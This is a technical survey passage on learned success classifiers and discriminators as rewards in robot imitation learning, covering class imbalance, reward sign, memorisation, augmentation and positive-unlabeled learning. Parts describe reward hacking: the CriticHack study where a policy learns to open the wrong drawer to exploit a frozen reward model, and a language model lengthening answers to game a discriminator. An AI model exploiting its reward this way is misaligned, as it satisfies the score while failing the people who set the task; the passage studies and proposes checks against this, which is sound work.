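The correction is partial because the confirmed state also stays in the replay pool from which VICE-RAQ draws its negatives. In the mug task below, the state would be one of about 80 positives and one of up to 6,200 negatives. If both classes carry equal total weight, its positive label counts for far more than its negative one. This advantage shrinks if the policy fills the pool with similar successes.

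The replay pool also made training practical on a real robot, because the original VICE learned only from its latest runs and needed millions of steps. Singh and colleagues trained a robot arm from camera images on three tasks, each with 80 success photographs, and tested each policy in ten trials. RAQ without VICE learns only from the photographs and the user's answers, and the frozen classifier never changes.

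| Task | Training time | Questions | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 90 minutes | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

In the mug task, VICE went from failing every trial to succeeding in every trial with at most 25 additional positives. In the bookshelf task, 75 user answers without refreshed negatives produced no successes. The user labeled fewer than one in 200 states in every task. Ten trials are too few to distinguish a perfect policy from one that fails occasionally, but enough to show that the frozen classifier did not work.

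### Success classifiers in current robots

Frozen classifiers are still common, however. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that learned to assemble computer parts and flip objects in a pan. It trains one success classifier per task before reinforcement learning begins. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. Most policies reached near-perfect success rates within 1 to 2.5 hours.

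This is surprising given the earlier failures of frozen classifiers, but HIL-SERL gives its policies much more guidance. Training starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong, so the policy probably has few chances to reach states that the classifier mistakes for success. *PAKT* (2026) uses the same approach on four assembly tasks and pays the reward only if the classifier's score exceeds 0.85. This high threshold rejects doubtful cases, but not failures that the classifier mistakenly scores above it.

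Frozen classifiers can also fail because the room changes. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, compared a frozen classifier with one that keeps learning while the robot works. A person confirms successes as they occur, and the confirmed frames become new positives. All other frames become provisional negatives, including any successes that the person did not confirm. The system has several protections against false positives:

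- The classifier's score must exceed 0.95 for two frames in a row before it pays a reward.
- A frame that the classifier rewarded does not become a positive unless a person confirms it.
- An updated classifier takes effect only if it passes a test on held-out frames, and then only gradually.

After scene changes, the frozen classifier's agreement with the human confirmations fell to about 46% on one task and 40% on another, where guessing would give 50%. The updated classifier ended at about 96% and 91%. This comparison favors the updated classifier because the test labels follow the same rule as its training labels, which counts a success that nobody confirmed as a failure. The robots' success rates are better evidence. Under changed lighting, the full system succeeded in 93% and 73% of trials on these tasks, compared with 70% and 47% without the updates.

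Other teams are replacing the separate classifier for each task with one large model that takes a video and the instruction as input. *Robometer* (2026) uses such a model to detect success and end the attempt. The paper reports that another model, RoboReward, often gave the top score when a robot moved the wrong object on a cluttered table. *TOPReward* (2026) uses a general vision-language model without any reward training, and computes the score from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. On 279 recorded attempts, its AUC for telling success from failure was 0.965, compared with 0.930 for Robometer.

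A reward with a high AUC can still be unsafe to optimize. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers, with Robometer as a frozen reward. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9. With the true success signal, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% before training, 24% after training with Robometer and 10% after training with the true signal.

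Before training, Robometer's AUC for distinguishing successes from all failures was 0.85. Against wrong-drawer cases, which made up about 17% of the failures, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Against the rest it was about 0.91. The weighted average is 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85, so the weakness that the robot then learns to exploit in training lowers the overall AUC only from about 0.91 to 0.85.

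Wrong-drawer failures can become more common even if Robometer scores them below successes. When a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt earned the average for its type, β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while attempts that accomplish little would become less common.

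This suggests a test that engineers can run before training. They label a few hundred attempts by the untrained policy and check whether any type of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. The test was right in all nine of the studies where Luo and colleagues applied it. Luo and colleagues also found a repair that works in simulation. Before scoring an attempt, they move the objects that the instruction does not mention back to where they started and render the images again. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then appears to have accomplished nothing. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, and successes rose by 14.1.

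They recommend training new reward models with negative examples that show the right action on the wrong object. VICE would collect such examples automatically once its policy began opening the wrong drawer, but it would also label correct openings as bad.

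## What a growing share of bad examples does to the reward

By the end of the mug task, VICE-RAQ could hold about 80 positives and 6,200 generated negatives. This class imbalance grows with the replay pool, and its simplest effect is to lower every score by a predictable amount.

GAIL's loss averages each class separately, so the number of examples drops out. Suppose instead that the discriminator trains on n positives and m negatives in one heap, with every example counting equally. At each output x, the best D(x) now maximizes

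n·p(x) ln D(x) + m·q(x) ln(1 − D(x)),

and the same calculation as before gives D(x) = n·p(x) / (n·p(x) + m·q(x)). Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds that x is a positive. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ln(D(x) / (1 − D(x))) = ln r(x) + ln(n/m)

As before, r(x) is the density ratio. The left side is the log-odds, which a neural network computes before converting it to a score between 0 and 1. The last term is the same for every output.

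An output that is equally common among the positives and the negatives has a density ratio of r = 1. With equal numbers of each, its log-odds are 0 and its score is 0.5. With 99 negatives for every positive, its log-odds are ln(1/99) = −4.6 and its score is 0.01. An output with r = 4 falls from 0.8 to 0.04, so it still ranks higher. But a fixed threshold becomes harder to reach. A robot that is rewarded only for scores above 0.5 would now need a density ratio above 99 rather than above 1.

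### Where the shift cancels

If the policy receives one reward per finished output, subtracting 4.6 from every reward doesn't change which output is best. The shift also cancels in GRPO's advantages, but only if the reward is the log-odds. With that reward, four answers with density ratios of 4, 1, 1 and 0.25 have advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 at any class ratio. If the reward is the score D, the advantages are the same with balanced data, but at 1:99 they become 1.69, −0.38, −0.38 and −0.92, so training would also discourage the two middle answers.

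With a pairwise loss, the shift never arises, because each comparison contains one positive and one negative however large the pool is.

### Rewards that add up over time

Robots usually receive a reward at every step, and many of their tasks can end early because the robot falls over or reaches its goal. Most imitation methods implicitly assign zero reward after the run ends. If every step gives a reward of −4.6, the best policy is to end the run as soon as possible. A policy that gets a positive reward at every step collects more by prolonging the run, even when the task is to finish quickly.

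Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) that the usual reward formulas have such preferences built in. The table shows the log-odds reward for an output with a density ratio of 1.

| Reward | Balanced data | 99 negatives per positive | Built-in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D), used by GAIL | 0.69 | 0.01 | Keep going |
| ln D | −0.69 | −4.61 | Stop early |
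| ln D − ln(1 − D), the log-odds | 0 | −4.60 | Depends on the sign |

The smallest example has two locations and a goal. The expert moves from the first location to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes to the second location, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal. The ideal discriminator between these two policies assigns 0.5 to the move from the first location to the second, 2/3 to the move to the goal and 0 to the move back. GAIL's rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, so the expert's route totals 1.79 and the detour 2.48. Even if later rewards are discounted by 1% per step, the direct route wins only if the reward for moving from the first location to the second is less than about 2% of the reward for reaching the goal.

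Kostrikov and colleagues also trained the one-legged robot Hopper with a discriminator that had learned nothing and always output 0.5. Hopper's runs end when it falls, so the resulting constant reward of 0.69 per step rewards staying upright. The policy reached a reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioral cloning without using any expert data. Part of GAIL's success on robots like this may therefore come from the sign of its reward rather than from the expert data.

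The same sign hurt performance on two tasks in which a simulated arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. Given 600 human demonstrations, a policy trained on GAIL's reward failed completely. The log-odds reward, used by VICE and by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a relative of GAIL, can cause the opposite problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's behavior, so every step earns a negative reward and policies often learn to end the run.

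DAC fixes this by having the discriminator score the ending too. After each expert or policy run that reaches an end, the algorithm adds an artificial state that repeats forever, marked by an extra input. If the expert's runs end at the goal and the policy's don't, this state is more common among the positive examples and gets a high reward. With this change, the arm quickly learned both tasks.

DAC keeps a growing replay pool, but each update draws equally many examples from the pool and from the expert recordings, so imbalance did not cause these biases. Its fix would still neutralize a shift caused by imbalance, because it treats every run as continuing forever. A deduction of 4.6 per step then lowers every total by 4.6/(1 − 0.99) = 460, no matter when the run actually ends.

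The sign of the reward still matters in recent systems. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) compares formulas that turn the density ratio into a reward. AIRL's formula did slightly better than GAIL's on simulated robots, where every run lasted 1,000 steps. But AIRL's formula and ln D both did poorly on MinAtar, a set of small arcade games with no fixed length. Chirra and colleagues think this is likely because mostly negative rewards encouraged policies to end the game.

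They then had a language model propose new formulas as code and tested 200 of them on one game. The winner was

0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

where x is the log density ratio and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This reward stays between 0 and 1 and is almost zero for x below −1.8, where GAIL's formula still pays for nearly random behavior. It beat the older formulas on the two games left out of the search. The advantage depended on how they regularized the discriminator, however, and with no regularization GAIL's formula did better across the three games.

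The new formula is also sensitive to an imbalance between good and bad examples. An output with a density ratio of 1 should earn a reward of 0.25, but with 99 bad examples for every good one and no correction, it would earn about 0.000001. Because the reward is never negative, it could still favor detours.

### When weighting stops working

Giving each good example a larger weight in the loss can correct this shift. With 99 bad examples for every good one, a weight of 99 adds ln 99 ≈ 4.6 to the log-odds, which cancels the shift. In deep networks, however, the effect of the weighting can fade as training continues.

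Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They weighted the two classes at ratios of up to 256:1 in either direction. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data they made almost no difference. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, but only after more than 100 passes, whereas engineers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four.

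The exponential shape of the loss explains this. For a correctly classified example, the cross-entropy loss is roughly e^(−u), where the margin u is how far the log-odds lie on the correct side of zero. A weight w changes the loss to w·e^(−u), which equals e^(−(u − ln w)), so even a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by about 5.5. Once a network separates its training data perfectly, training can keep lowering the loss by enlarging all the margins, and a difference of 5.5 matters less and less.

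Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that under certain conditions the weights do not change the margin that training approaches in the limit. They do affect how quickly training converges, and convergence can be very slow. For linear classifiers, the bound on the remaining gap shrinks like 1/ln t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. If the classes overlap, the weights also permanently affect where a linear boundary lies.

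Penalizing large network weights or stopping early preserves some of the effect of class weights, because both keep the margins from growing without limit. Byrd and Lipton object that the strength of the correction then depends on a setting chosen for other reasons. At first the policy's outputs look nothing like the positives, so a discriminator can separate them easily. Class weights should work once the policy imitates the positives well, because its outputs then overlap with them.

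The effect of class imbalance itself did not wear off. When Byrd and Lipton removed examples from one class, the networks assigned more images to the larger class, even when the images were random noise or showed neither cats nor dogs. Weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. If discriminators behave the same way, a large pool of negatives would make them more likely to reject new kinds of output, whether good or bad.

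Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, found a more drastic effect, which they call minority collapse. They trained image classifiers on ten classes, some large and some small. Once the large classes were big enough relative to the small ones, the network's final layer gave all the small classes equal probabilities for any image. In another test, they kept each small class at five or six images and enlarged only the large classes. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, accuracy on the small classes got worse.

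Minority collapse requires at least two small classes that can merge. A discriminator has only one small class, the positives, so the result does not apply to it directly. It could apply to a reward model that sorts outputs into several grades, if two or more of the good grades are rare.

### Verifiers that call everything wrong

Language-model verifiers provide more direct evidence. A verifier is a reward model that judges whether an answer is correct, often after writing out its reasoning. *RL Tango* (2025) trained a verifier alongside a policy that solved math problems, and rewarded the verifier for correct verdicts. Early on, most solutions were wrong, and the verifier soon labeled every solution incorrect. If 90% of solutions are wrong, a verifier that does this earns the reward 90% of the time.

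*Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo et al., 2025) reports the same drift when about 75% of the examples were wrong solutions. Drawing equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions solved it. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) balances its data in advance for the same reason.

*RL Tango* instead weights each example by the inverse square root of its class's size. With 90 wrong solutions and 10 correct ones, this reduces the imbalance in total weight from 9:1 to 3:1. Byrd and Lipton observed that the effect of such weights fades during training, but this is probably not a concern here, because the verifier gets only about a hundred updates, mostly on fresh solutions.

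The bias reverses when good examples are the majority. Process reward models score each step of a solution, and in PRM800K, a common training set for them, 73.1% of the steps are correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that existing models consistently label too many steps correct. The log-odds formula predicts some of this bias, since a step with a density ratio of 1 would score 0.73.

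Imbalance matters less when the model only has to rank answers. *Athena* (2025) trained a process reward model on steps of which 79% were good, then used it to choose the best of eight answers to visual math problems. Accuracy was 74.8% without rebalancing, 75.2% when solutions with errors appeared two or five times as often, and 74.9% at ten times. Shifting every answer's reward by the same amount would not change these choices. But in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025), the mix of answers from a large model and a smaller one did affect ranking. It hardly changed how well the reward model separated good answers from bad, but it did change how well the model picked out the better of the good ones.

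The labels for the two verifiers that collapsed recorded whether the final answer was correct, not where the solution came from. No published experiment appears to measure what happens to a language-model reward model when its positives stay fixed and its generated negatives accumulate.

### Correcting the balance

Logit adjustment corrects the network's output instead of changing the training data. As *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains, it subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's output. With two classes, this removes exactly the ln(n/m) term. The adjustment takes almost no computation, but it cannot fix log-odds that don't follow the formula. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that it also assumes the examples within each class have the same distribution in training and in use.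 That assumption fails in the training loop, because the policy's next outputs will differ from those in the pool.

Applying two corrections for class imbalance at once can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested balanced sampling and logit adjustment, separately and together, on 100 image classes, the largest with 100 times as many examples as the smallest. Accuracy on the common classes was 64.3% with balanced sampling and 62.4% with logit adjustment, but 48.7% with both. If a discriminator's pool has 1 good example for every 99 bad ones, balanced batches already give an output with a density ratio of 1 a score of 0.5. Also adding the logit adjustment of 4.6 to its log-odds would raise that score to 0.99.

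Balanced batches are the simplest choice, and the evidence from verifiers favors them. Discarding most of the negatives is one way to balance the batches, but the discriminator can't learn to penalize a trick that is missing from its training data, and a sample of 200 negatives has an 82% chance of missing a trick that appears in one output per thousand.

The alternative is to keep all the negatives and repeat the positives. DAC can work with as few as 200 expert state-action pairs and updates the discriminator about once per step of the robot. If each update drew 100 examples from each class, a run of a million steps would use every positive about 500,000 times and the average negative 100 times. Repetition restores the class balance but adds no new positives, and it gives the discriminator many chances to memorize the ones it has.

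## Discriminators that memorise a small set of good examples

In the formula D = p/(p + q), p is how common an output is among all possible good examples, but training supplies only a finite list. With 200 examples, the estimate of p is 1/200 for each of them and 0 for every other output. A policy that draws pictures or moves an arm almost never reproduces a stored example exactly, so q, which is how common an output is among the policy's own, is practically zero for those examples. The discriminator with the lowest training loss therefore scores the stored examples 1 and everything the policy produces 0, whether good or bad.

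Such a discriminator would be useless as a reward. Real networks don't fully reach this solution, but long training on few examples pushes them toward it. They can memorise the examples one by one or pick up an incidental feature, such as a lamp that was on in every photograph.

### What happens to image generators

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator takes the place of the policy, and real photographs are the positives. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) tested a discriminator trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. It classified over 98% of the training photographs correctly but only 50% to 55% of held-out ones, which is close to chance. They did not consider this a fault, because a discriminator is meant to give the generator a useful signal. Their generator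 produced the best ImageNet pictures of its time.

Memorisation does more damage when there is less training data. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports results from training on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on the training photographs but fell below 30% on held-out ones, so it classified most of the held-out photographs as generated.

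In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) tracked this process on subsets of FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits, by recording the discriminator's log-odds for training photographs, held-out photographs and generated images. At first, the scores of real and generated images overlapped. Then the scores of training photographs rose and those of generated images fell, while held-out photographs scored increasingly like generated images. Image quality began to worsen at about the point where the scores of training photographs and generated images no longer overlapped enough. This happened sooner with smaller datasets.

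The table shows their results in Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better. The last column uses their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA).

| Training photographs | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 (with mirror images) | 3.71 | 3.81 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
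| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |

A generator that copied the 1,000 training photographs would get about the same FID as ADA in the last row, so we can't use FID to tell good generation from copying at this dataset size.

Simpler remedies helped much less than ADA. With 2,000 photographs, randomly disabling parts of the discriminator lowered the FID from 79 to 67, while ADA lowered it to 16. Making the discriminator smaller usually hurt quality and did not prevent overfitting. Karras and colleagues also examined the signal that the generator receives and found that, without augmentation, the discriminator came to rely on a handful of features, so the generator could produce nonsense in every other respect.

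### Adjusting the augmentation during training

Augmentation means distorting images at random, for example by flipping, rotating, shifting or recoloring them. The discriminator then rarely sees the same image twice, which makes individual images harder to memorize.

Zhao and colleagues tried three ways of distorting images on the full CIFAR-10 set, and only one improved on the FID of 9.59 obtained without these distortions. When they distorted only the real photographs, the generator learned to reproduce the distortions, and the FID rose to 49.38. When they distorted both real and generated images, but only while training the discriminator, the FID rose to 126.96. That discriminator correctly classified over 90% of distorted images but fewer than 10% of undistorted generated images, which were the ones it scored during the generator's updates. When they also distorted the images in the generator's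 updates, the FID fell to 8.59. A reward model trained on distorted outputs could suffer from the same mismatch if it then scores clean ones.

The right amount of augmentation depends on the size of the dataset, and it changes during training. ADA therefore measures overfitting and adjusts the amount as it goes. Karras and colleagues tested two measures, both based on averages of the discriminator's log-odds:

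r_v = (training average − held-out average) / (training average − generated average)

r_t = average sign of the log-odds on training photographs

If the averages are 2 for training photographs, −1 for held-out ones and −2 for generated images, r_v is 3/4, because the held-out average is three quarters of the way from the training average to the generated one. The second measure, r_t, needs no held-out data. It is the share of training photographs that the discriminator calls real minus the share it calls generated. Both measures worked, and Karras and colleagues chose r_t with a target of 0.6, at which the discriminator calls 80% of its training photographs real.

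Each distortion happens with probability p, which starts at 0. After every 256 images, the algorithm raises p slightly if r_t is above 0.6 and lowers it slightly if r_t is below. Steps of this size take p from 0 to 1 in about 500,000 images.

Too much augmentation can leak into the generated images. Suppose the algorithm turns every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. Each direction then makes up 25% of the images whether the generator draws faces upright or sideways, so the discriminator can't penalise sideways faces. If the algorithm applies this random turn only with probability p, an upright photograph stays upright with probability 1 − p + p/4. At p = 0.8, 40% of the photographs stay upright and 20% end up in each of the other three directions. If the generator drew faces turned by 90 degrees, 40% would stay at 90 degrees and only 20% would be upright, so the discriminator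 could tell them from the photographs.

More generally, Karras and colleagues prove that a distortion can't leak if the mix of original images can be worked out from the mix of distorted ones. Even blanking out 90% of the images meets this condition, because the other 10% still have the original mix. In practice, they found leaks unlikely as long as p stayed below 0.8. With only 2,000 photographs, the algorithm raised p above 0.8, and quality had already started to decline at about 0.5.

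### A robot discriminator that memorized block positions

Augmentation does not help much when the discriminator has to be able to see the incidental feature. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained a simulated arm to lift a red block, using camera images and 100 human demonstrations. A version of GAIL with augmentation scored about 165 out of 200. When they added irrelevant blue and green blocks, one of each, the score fell to about 30.

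The discriminator had memorized where the blocks lay at the start of each demonstration, so it could recognize the policy's images by any other arrangement. A robot can't change where the blocks were before it moved, whereas an image generator controls every pixel and can at least copy an incidental feature.

Żołna and colleagues supported this explanation with three experiments:

- They started the policy's training runs from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer gave away the source. The policy did much better, even though the tests still used new positions.
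- They recorded 25 more demonstrations and did not train on them. The discriminator's scores approached 1 on the training demonstrations but stayed below 0.5 on the new ones.
- They replaced the discriminator with a rule that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every policy frame a reward of 0, as a perfect memorizer would. With the extra blocks, the policy learned almost nothing. Without them, it still earned about half as much as their best method, probably because its own training data included the demonstrations.

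Once the arm moves well, clumsiness no longer gives the policy away, and the block positions are the best remaining clue.

Their remedy, called TRAIL, uses frames that contain no information about skill. In the first ten frames of a run, the robot has barely moved, so a discriminator that can tell the demonstrator's early frames from the policy's must be using incidental features. Write G for the usual discriminator objective, which is the logistic loss with its sign reversed. TRAIL maximizes

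G(ordinary frames) − G(early frames) if accuracy on the early frames is at least 50%

G(ordinary frames) otherwise

The subtracted term trains the discriminator to misclassify early frames, which makes it unlearn the block positions. Switching the term off when accuracy on those frames falls below 50% keeps the discriminator from learning the reverse rule.

With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180, better than the human demonstrators. Without augmentation, it scored about 10. Both TRAIL and the version of GAIL that scored 30 also ended a training run once the discriminator's scores had stayed high for ten steps. This kept most successes out of the negative examples, so the discriminator could still use success to identify the expert.

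The constraint works only if the engineer can find data that show the incidental features and nothing else. The first frames of a run don't show differences that appear later, and it is hard to say which part of a written answer could be used in the same way.

### Early separation in TAD

A discriminator may also separate the two sources perfectly because they really are different. Zhu and Wang (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *TAD*, published in October. They trained a seven-billion-parameter robot model, the student, to put an object on a plate in simulation. The positives came from a teacher with the same architecture, which succeeded 93.8% of the time, while the student initially succeeded 26.2% of the time. They ran the teacher 1,280 times at the start, took ten samples from each run, and never added to these 12,800 examples.

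| Settings | Discriminator accuracy | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Robot states and actions, 100 discriminator updates per round | about 99.8% | 25.4% |
| 8 updates per round, softened labels | 70–80% | about 26% |
| Joint positions only, log-odds reward, weight decay, replay of the last four batches | about 78% | 26.2% |
| Same discriminator settings, student's learning rate 25 times higher | — | 68.8% |
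| The same, followed by a phase with four passes over each batch | — | 76.6% |

The first discriminator reached its high accuracy within a few rounds. It may have memorized the teacher's runs, or it may have detected a real difference in movement, since a student that fails three times out of four moves differently from its teacher. The student's initial training also used other demonstrations, and TAD, unlike some language-model methods, has no discriminator warmup, so an early gap is unsurprising. Zhu and Wang did not score any held-out teacher runs, so their results can't show whether the discriminator memorized.

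Weakening the discriminator lowered its accuracy but did not help the student. The large improvement came with a higher student learning rate, though the runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison is not clean. But a rival method in which the teacher scores the student's actions directly also reached only 28.1% at the lowest learning rate, and 81.6% at the higher one. This suggests that the student's slow learning was a large part of the problem. A gradient penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change, made little difference (69.1%).

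TAD's best result took five times as many student runs as the rival method, but no more teacher data. The reward also can't account for the object, because joint positions contain no information about it. An arm that makes the right movements with an empty gripper can score as well as one that carries the object.

Discriminator accuracy can also be low when the policy is bad. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL on a robot version of the tabletop game Klask. The discriminator's accuracy was only 55–60%, close to what it would be if the policy matched the expert, but the policy played badly and mostly hovered near the center. When they varied only the distance between the player's peg and the ball, the discriminator's score stayed between 0.50 and 0.52. The discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball, but it gave almost no reward for doing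 so.

Sohm and colleagues suspect the discriminator may have relied on speed instead, since the expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 meters per second and the policy's were almost always 1.0. But a cutoff at 0.5 would have separated nearly all of these commands, so the discriminator's accuracy of 55–60% suggests that it made little use of speed. This may be because the researchers paused its training whenever it recognized more than 75% of the policy's samples.

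### Testing with held-out positives

Engineers can check for memorization by setting aside some positives before training. Held-out and training positives come from the same source, so a discriminator that has learned what they have in common should give both similar scores. The test consists of tracking the average score of the training positives, the held-out positives and the policy's outputs:

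- If both groups of positives score alike and above the policy's outputs, what the discriminator has learned carries over to new examples from the same source.
- If the training positives score high and the held-out ones score like the policy's outputs, the discriminator has memorized its examples. A new good output would then earn no more than a mediocre one.
- If all three score alike, either the policy matches the positives or the discriminator has learned very little.

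A falling held-out score doesn't by itself show memorization, because the score also falls as the policy improves. In that case, the score on the training positives falls too. The r_t measure can't replace the held-out score, because it uses only training positives. For TAD's first discriminator, r_t would have been close to 1 whether or not the discriminator had memorized anything.

The held-out set has to contain whole recordings, not single frames. If Żołna and colleagues had split their demonstrations frame by frame, the same block positions would have appeared in both groups, and the memorisation would have gone undetected. A small held-out set also gives noisy results. With 25 demonstrations, the share that scores above 0.5 has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

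The test is also useful for frozen discriminators. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes one that scored answers only by length and topic. As a language model trained against it, the answers grew longer, and the AUC for ranking held-out expert answers above the model's fell to 0.094 in one setting and 0.057 in another. The discriminator therefore ranked the model's answer above the expert's in more than 90% of comparisons, which shows that the model had learned to exploit the score.

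If the test shows memorization, augmentation and TRAIL's constraint are possible remedies. Xu and Denil report that treating the policy's outputs as unlabeled also addresses GAIL's overfitting.

But held-out positives cannot show that a discriminator relies on a feature all the positives share. In another experiment, Żołna and colleagues gave the demonstrator's robot a gripper of a different color from the policy's. Held-out demonstrations would show the same gripper color as the other demonstrations, so they would score well even if the discriminator used only that color. TRAIL's early frames can reveal this shortcut. Another check is to have a person perform the task on the policy's robot. If the discriminator gives those recordings low scores, it is responding to the equipment rather than the skill.

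## Treating the agent's own behaviour as unlabeled

Augmentation and TRAIL's constraint keep the discriminator from using incidental features. Xu and Denil address the reason it would use them, which is that some of its labels are wrong.

People usually train an imitator to get a task done, so Xu and Denil treat the demonstrations as examples of success rather than of one expert's behavior. By that standard, if 40 of the policy's 100 attempts succeed, the discriminator's negative labels for those 40 are wrong. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) concludes that these wrong labels can significantly hinder adversarial imitation.

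Xu and Denil therefore leave the policy's outputs unlabeled and use positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabeled mix of good and bad examples. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2018), gives medical records as an example of such data. They list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have, so someone without a diabetes diagnosis may still have diabetes.

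### Estimating the cost of failures that nobody labeled

Suppose first that someone had sorted the policy's outputs into good and bad. Let η be the class prior, the share of outputs that are good. A classifier D would then minimize

ηA + (1 − η)B,

where A is the average of −ln D(x) over good outputs and B is the average of −ln(1 − D(x)) over bad ones. The positives provide an estimate of A, but B requires a set of failures.

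PU learning gets B by subtraction. Let U be the average of −ln(1 − D(x)) over all the policy's outputs, and P the same average over the positives. If the good outputs in the pool resemble the positives, then

U = ηP + (1 − η)B, so (1 − η)B = U − ηP.

The loss becomes ηA + U − ηP, and none of its terms needs a labeled failure.

Suppose 40 of 100 policy outputs are successes, so η = 0.4, and the classifier gives 0.9 to the demonstrations and the 40 successes and 0.1 to the 60 failures. The loss for labeling an output bad is 2.303 at a score of 0.9 and 0.105 at a score of 0.1. The average loss over the 100 outputs is U = 0.4 × 2.303 + 0.6 × 0.105 = 0.984. Subtracting ηP = 0.4 × 2.303 = 0.921 leaves 0.063, the contribution of the 60 failures. An ordinary discriminator would count the 0.921 as error and lower the successes' scores to reduce it.

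### When the estimate falls below zero

The subtraction is only valid if the classifier scores the pool's successes like the positives. Suppose a deep network has memorized the demonstrations and scores them 0.9, but scores all 100 policy outputs 0.1. The estimated loss on the failures is then 0.105 − 0.921 = −0.816, although the true loss can't be negative. The total loss is −0.774, compared with 0.105 for the classifier that got everything right, so minimizing the loss favours the memorizing network. Raising the demonstrations' scores to 0.999 lowers the estimate further, to −2.66, and it has no lower limit.

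Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stop this by not letting the estimate count for less than zero:

loss = ηA + max(0, U − ηP)

Their algorithm also repairs the damage. It computes U − ηP on each small batch of data and takes an ordinary training step if the result is at least −β, where β is a tolerance that engineers can set to zero or higher. If the result is below −β, the algorithm drops the first term of the loss and takes a step that raises U − ηP.

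Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. Without the correction, the training loss went negative and performance on test digits got worse. The corrected network ended with a lower test loss than both the uncorrected one and an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. In larger tests on four datasets, each with 1,000 labeled positives, the uncorrected method overfitted on all four and the correction fixed the overfitting.

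Xu and Denil's method, positive-unlabeled reward learning (PURL), uses the corrected loss with the replay pool as the unlabeled data. Kiryo and colleagues' algorithm is a better guide for implementation than the PURL paper. The paper's general formula is right, but its logistic version swaps the averages over expert and policy data, and its pseudocode gives the same gradient for the ordinary and the reverse step.

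### PURL on three simulated tasks

Xu and Denil tested PURL on a walking robot, an arm lifting a toy banana, and the same arm stacking a red block on a blue one. The discriminators worked from camera images and received 50 expert recordings for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. Xu and Denil ran each method five times.

On the walking task, every version of GAIL came close to the expert, with or without PU learning. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation learned nothing. GAIL with augmentation did better, but the PU version with the non-negative correction learned faster and nearly matched the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. The PU version did much better than GAIL but fell short of the best possible performance. All the PU versions also used augmentation, so these results do not show how well PU learning works without it.

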